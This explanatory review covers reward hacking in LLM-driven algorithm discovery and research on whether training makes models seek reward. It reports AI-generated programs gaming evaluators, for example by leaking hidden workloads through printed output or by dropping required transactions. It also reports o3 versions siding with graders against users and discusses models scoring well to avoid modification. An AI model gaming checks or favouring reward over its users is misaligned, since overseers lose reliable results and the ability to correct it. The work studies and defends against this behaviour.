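Bäuerle and colleagues studied how 11 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve over three months. The participants ran more than 2,300 experiments on their own research problems, and the researchers analysed interviews, messages and system records. Reward hacking was a frequent failure. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The study is qualitative and does not measure how often this happened.

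Before starting a long search, participants could test the evaluator on a few programs, and a second language model checked the set-up for known weaknesses. Participants found these checks helpful, but exploits still commonly emerged later. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited evidence that their tools work. Participants did much of the repair by hand. They ran a short search, looked at what it produced, changed the evaluator and started again. They usually judged a result from a picture of the object, because the program that generated it could be over 1,000 lines long.

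CloudCast, a task that several research groups use to compare search methods, gives a clearer measure of the problem. The aim is to find a cheap way to copy data between cloud providers. In Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, the score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \text{cost}}.$$

Genuine solutions scored about 0.01, which corresponds to a cost of 99. Some programs instead used the evaluator to test different answers and pick the best. These typically scored above 0.015, a cost of less than 66.

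Sakarvadia and colleagues repaired their results by discarding every score above 0.015. That removes the obvious exploits, but it would keep an exploit that scored 0.012 and discard a real breakthrough that scored 0.016. The limit also works for only one version of the task. In another version, the best known cost is about 618, which would be a score of 0.0016, so an exploit could cut the cost by 80% without reaching the limit.

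Repairing the evaluator is safer. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) found faults in several evaluators that earlier researchers had used to compare search systems. The table shows three of them.

| Task | Fault | Best honest score | Exploiting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering a table | No check that the output contained the original rows | 0.737 | 0.994 |
| Balancing a future workload | Candidates could obtain the hidden workload | 0.153 | 0.201 |
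| Cleaning a noisy signal | No check on the length of the output | 0.795 | 0.926 |

They made three kinds of repair to the evaluator. It now checks that an output is a complete answer before scoring it. It runs each candidate separately from the scoring code, so the candidate can't interfere with the scoring. It also prevents candidates from accessing hidden data while they run.

Keeping the data secret was hard. The agent that wrote the programs had no access to the workload, but the programs did when the evaluator ran them. Blocking certain words in the code didn't help, because even without direct access a program could print its input, and the system returned this output to the agent as feedback. Since the evaluator used the same workloads every time, later programs could contain the answers. The repaired system no longer returns printed output.

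In the signal-cleaning task, Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran five systems again with the corrected evaluator.

| System | Original evaluator | Corrected evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 0.642 | 0.729 |
| EvoX | 0.731 | 0.729 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.817 | 0.764 |
| CORAL | 0.823 | 0.779 |
| AgentDiscover | 0.926 | 0.795 |

The ranking of the systems barely changed, but the gap between the best and worst fell from 0.28 to 0.07. Some of the change may be due to chance, because each figure comes from a single run.

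The corrected score still has a more basic problem, because it rewards smooth signals and the true signal isn't perfectly smooth. A perfect answer would score only 0.727, and all five systems score higher. Above 0.727, a higher score no longer means a more accurate signal, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues didn't change the formula because they wanted their results to remain comparable with earlier ones.

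### Inspectors, judges and held-out tests

In an evolutionary search, one exploit can spoil the rest of the search, because a program with an inflated score becomes the parent of many others. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a system called Vesper that tries to prevent this. After a program passes the evaluator, a second agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs flagged by this agent can't become parents.

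An inspector of this kind has to be very reliable. If it misses 10% of exploits and the search produces 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If an independent second inspection also misses 10%, this falls to 18%. The two inspections might not be independent, though, especially if the same language model does both.

When no exact evaluator exists, as with a proof written in ordinary language, the designer can ask several language models to judge each answer and use the lowest score. Suppose three judges each accept 20% of flawed proofs. If they make their mistakes independently, all three will accept only 0.8%, but if a search produces 1,000 flawed proofs, about eight will still pass. If the judges all make the same mistakes, 200 will pass. Using the lowest score also rejects more correct proofs. If each judge independently rejects 10% of them, 27% will fail.

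Held-out tests, which are cases the search never uses, are most useful for catching programs that fit the known cases too closely. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examines this problem with tasks in which a model must infer a general rule from examples. A model can satisfy a simple checker by encoding the examples instead of the rule, but such an answer will usually fail on new examples.

For programming contests, Farahbakhsh and colleagues let the search use public cases and held out the official tests for the final comparison. In one contest, AgentDiscover was slightly ahead of CORAL on the public cases, but CORAL was ahead by 0.4% on the official tests. A held-out test helps only if the search can't see its results, and it has the same faults as the original evaluator if both use the same scoring code. New tables wouldn't have exposed the programs that discarded the input rows, because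 the evaluator would have accepted those outputs too.

### Comparing search methods fairly

Even with a sound evaluator, a better score doesn't show that a search method is better, because scores vary by chance from run to run and researchers often compare methods on a single run. To test how much this matters, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve on five tasks with the same language model. They did 40 separate runs of 200 steps for each method on each task.

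From these records, they calculated the expected best score if a researcher had done only k of the n runs. If the scores in increasing order are v₁ to v_n, this is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} v_j \,\frac{\binom{j-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that run j is the best of k runs chosen at random, because the other k − 1 must come from the j − 1 runs below it.

Changing the number of runs can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose method A always scores 10, while method B scores 5 nine times out of ten and 20 the other time. With one run each, A scores 10 and B averages 6.5. With ten runs each, A's best score is still 10, but B's best score averages 14.8.

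Something similar happened on CloudCast. The scores below are in thousandths.

| Method | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

EvoX is the worst choice for a researcher who can do only one run, but the best for one who can do 40. However, the last column shows each method's highest score, so a single lucky run could determine the order, and another 40 runs might produce a different order.

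The best way to divide a fixed budget between runs and steps also varied by method. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, a task about scheduling the work of language models, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 steps. Giving both methods the same number of runs and steps would therefore favour one of them.

More runs also give a search more chances to find a fault in the evaluator. Another task was to schedule 100 database transactions so that they finish as quickly as possible. The evaluator didn't check that the schedule included every transaction. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one and scored 21,277. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 transactions in one of three workloads and scored 4,973. EvoX's best program was the only one that scheduled every transaction, and it had the lowest score, 4,386.

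Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs used this extreme exploit. A researcher would have had a 5% chance of seeing it in one run and a 44% chance in ten. The exploit also raised AdaEvolve's average score per run, which was 4,766, compared with about 4,250 for the other two. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,000, AdaEvolve's other 38 runs averaged only about 3,900, so its lead came entirely from the fault.

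Sakarvadia and colleagues tested whether it helps to build on earlier results at all. They compared 12 simple search methods with repeatedly asking the language model to improve the same starting program, without showing it any other attempts. Every method could use the same amount of text from the model. On each of five tasks, several search methods beat the repeated attempts, but which ones did depended on the task and the language model.

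Three well-known systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, did no better overall than the simple methods. Their average was higher on two tasks and lower on three. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a larger comparison of 30 search methods with equal budgets, in which none was reliably better than a simple baseline.

The programs in a search tend to become more alike over time, so Sakarvadia and colleagues also tested whether more variety would help. Rejecting new programs that were too similar to existing ones increased variety but didn't consistently raise the best score. The quality of the first 15 programs predicted success better. They therefore used part of the budget for independent attempts and started the search from the best of these. This improved the results of the three well-known systems by 2–21% with the same total budget.

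AgentDiscover lets the language model choose the search method. An agent can look up any earlier attempt in a database, run its own experiments and decide what to try next. When it gets stuck, a new agent takes over with the same database but without the old agent's train of thought. On a task to minimize a program's processor cycles, AgentDiscover reached 1,016 cycles after spending $25 on the language model. The best of four other systems reached 1,098 with a budget of $118.

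That result comes from one run per system, which Farahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They tested one component more carefully, a second agent that reads the records of earlier sessions and writes advice on how to search. They copied a search in progress, gave the advice to one copy and let both continue. In 15 such comparisons, the search with advice ended with a better score 10 times, a worse score 3 times and the same score twice. Starting both copies from the same point removes much of the luck, although 15 comparisons are still few.

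### Does training on a score make a model seek the score?

AlphaEvolve and AgentDiscover use the score to select programs, but some newer systems also use it to train the language model during the search. Training on a score could lead to reward-seeking, where a model learns to pursue a high score as a goal in itself and keeps doing so in new situations.

An exploit found during a search is weak evidence of this. AgentDiscover's instructions give the agent a target score and state that the purpose of the run is to beat it, so an agent that exploits a fault may be following its instructions too literally. Or it may have made an ordinary mistake, such as leaving out some transactions, which the search kept because it raised the score. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* cites reports that models trained by reinforcement learning have interfered with the tests of their code. Those reports are more worrying,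 but the behaviour alone doesn't show what the models were trying to do.

In most training tasks, the highest-scoring answer is also the one the user wants, so a model that seeks reward behaves like one that tries to help the user. Højmark and colleagues separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, published in July 2026 by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, then taught each version that its grader and its users or developers preferred different things. For example, a model might learn that the grader prefers short answers and users prefer long ones. If it then writes short answers, it is following the grader's preference over the users'.

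Versions from later in training sided with the grader more often. This directly measures a change in behaviour during reinforcement learning, but only in a single run. It doesn't show how strong the tendency is in released models, which do receive safety training.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) offers a possible explanation. It sets out a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

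Suppose, for example, that a model trains on 10,000 attempts in one environment. A habit that works only there can be reinforced in all 10,000, and so can reward-seeking, the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, a habit specific to one environment can be reinforced in only 100 attempts, while reward-seeking can still be reinforced in all 10,000. But wanting to help the user is also a general strategy, and would gain in the same way wherever the grader rewards real help. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where what the grader rewards differs from what helps the user, so faulty evaluators matter here too.

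Mallen and Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argue more broadly in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) that training selects behaviour, so it can favour any motivation that produces that behaviour. One such motivation is fitness-seeking, which means aiming for selection itself or something closely tied to it, such as reward. Another is a long-term goal that the model can pursue only if training preserves it, which gives the model a reason to score well for now. A third is a mixture of narrower drives that together happen to produce a high score.

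This is a conjecture about what training could produce, and we can't tell the three apart from a record of high scores. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues rules out some explanations, because a model whose only goal was to help its users would not side with the grader against them. But a model with a hidden long-term goal might also side with the grader, if it believed a low score would lead to its modification.
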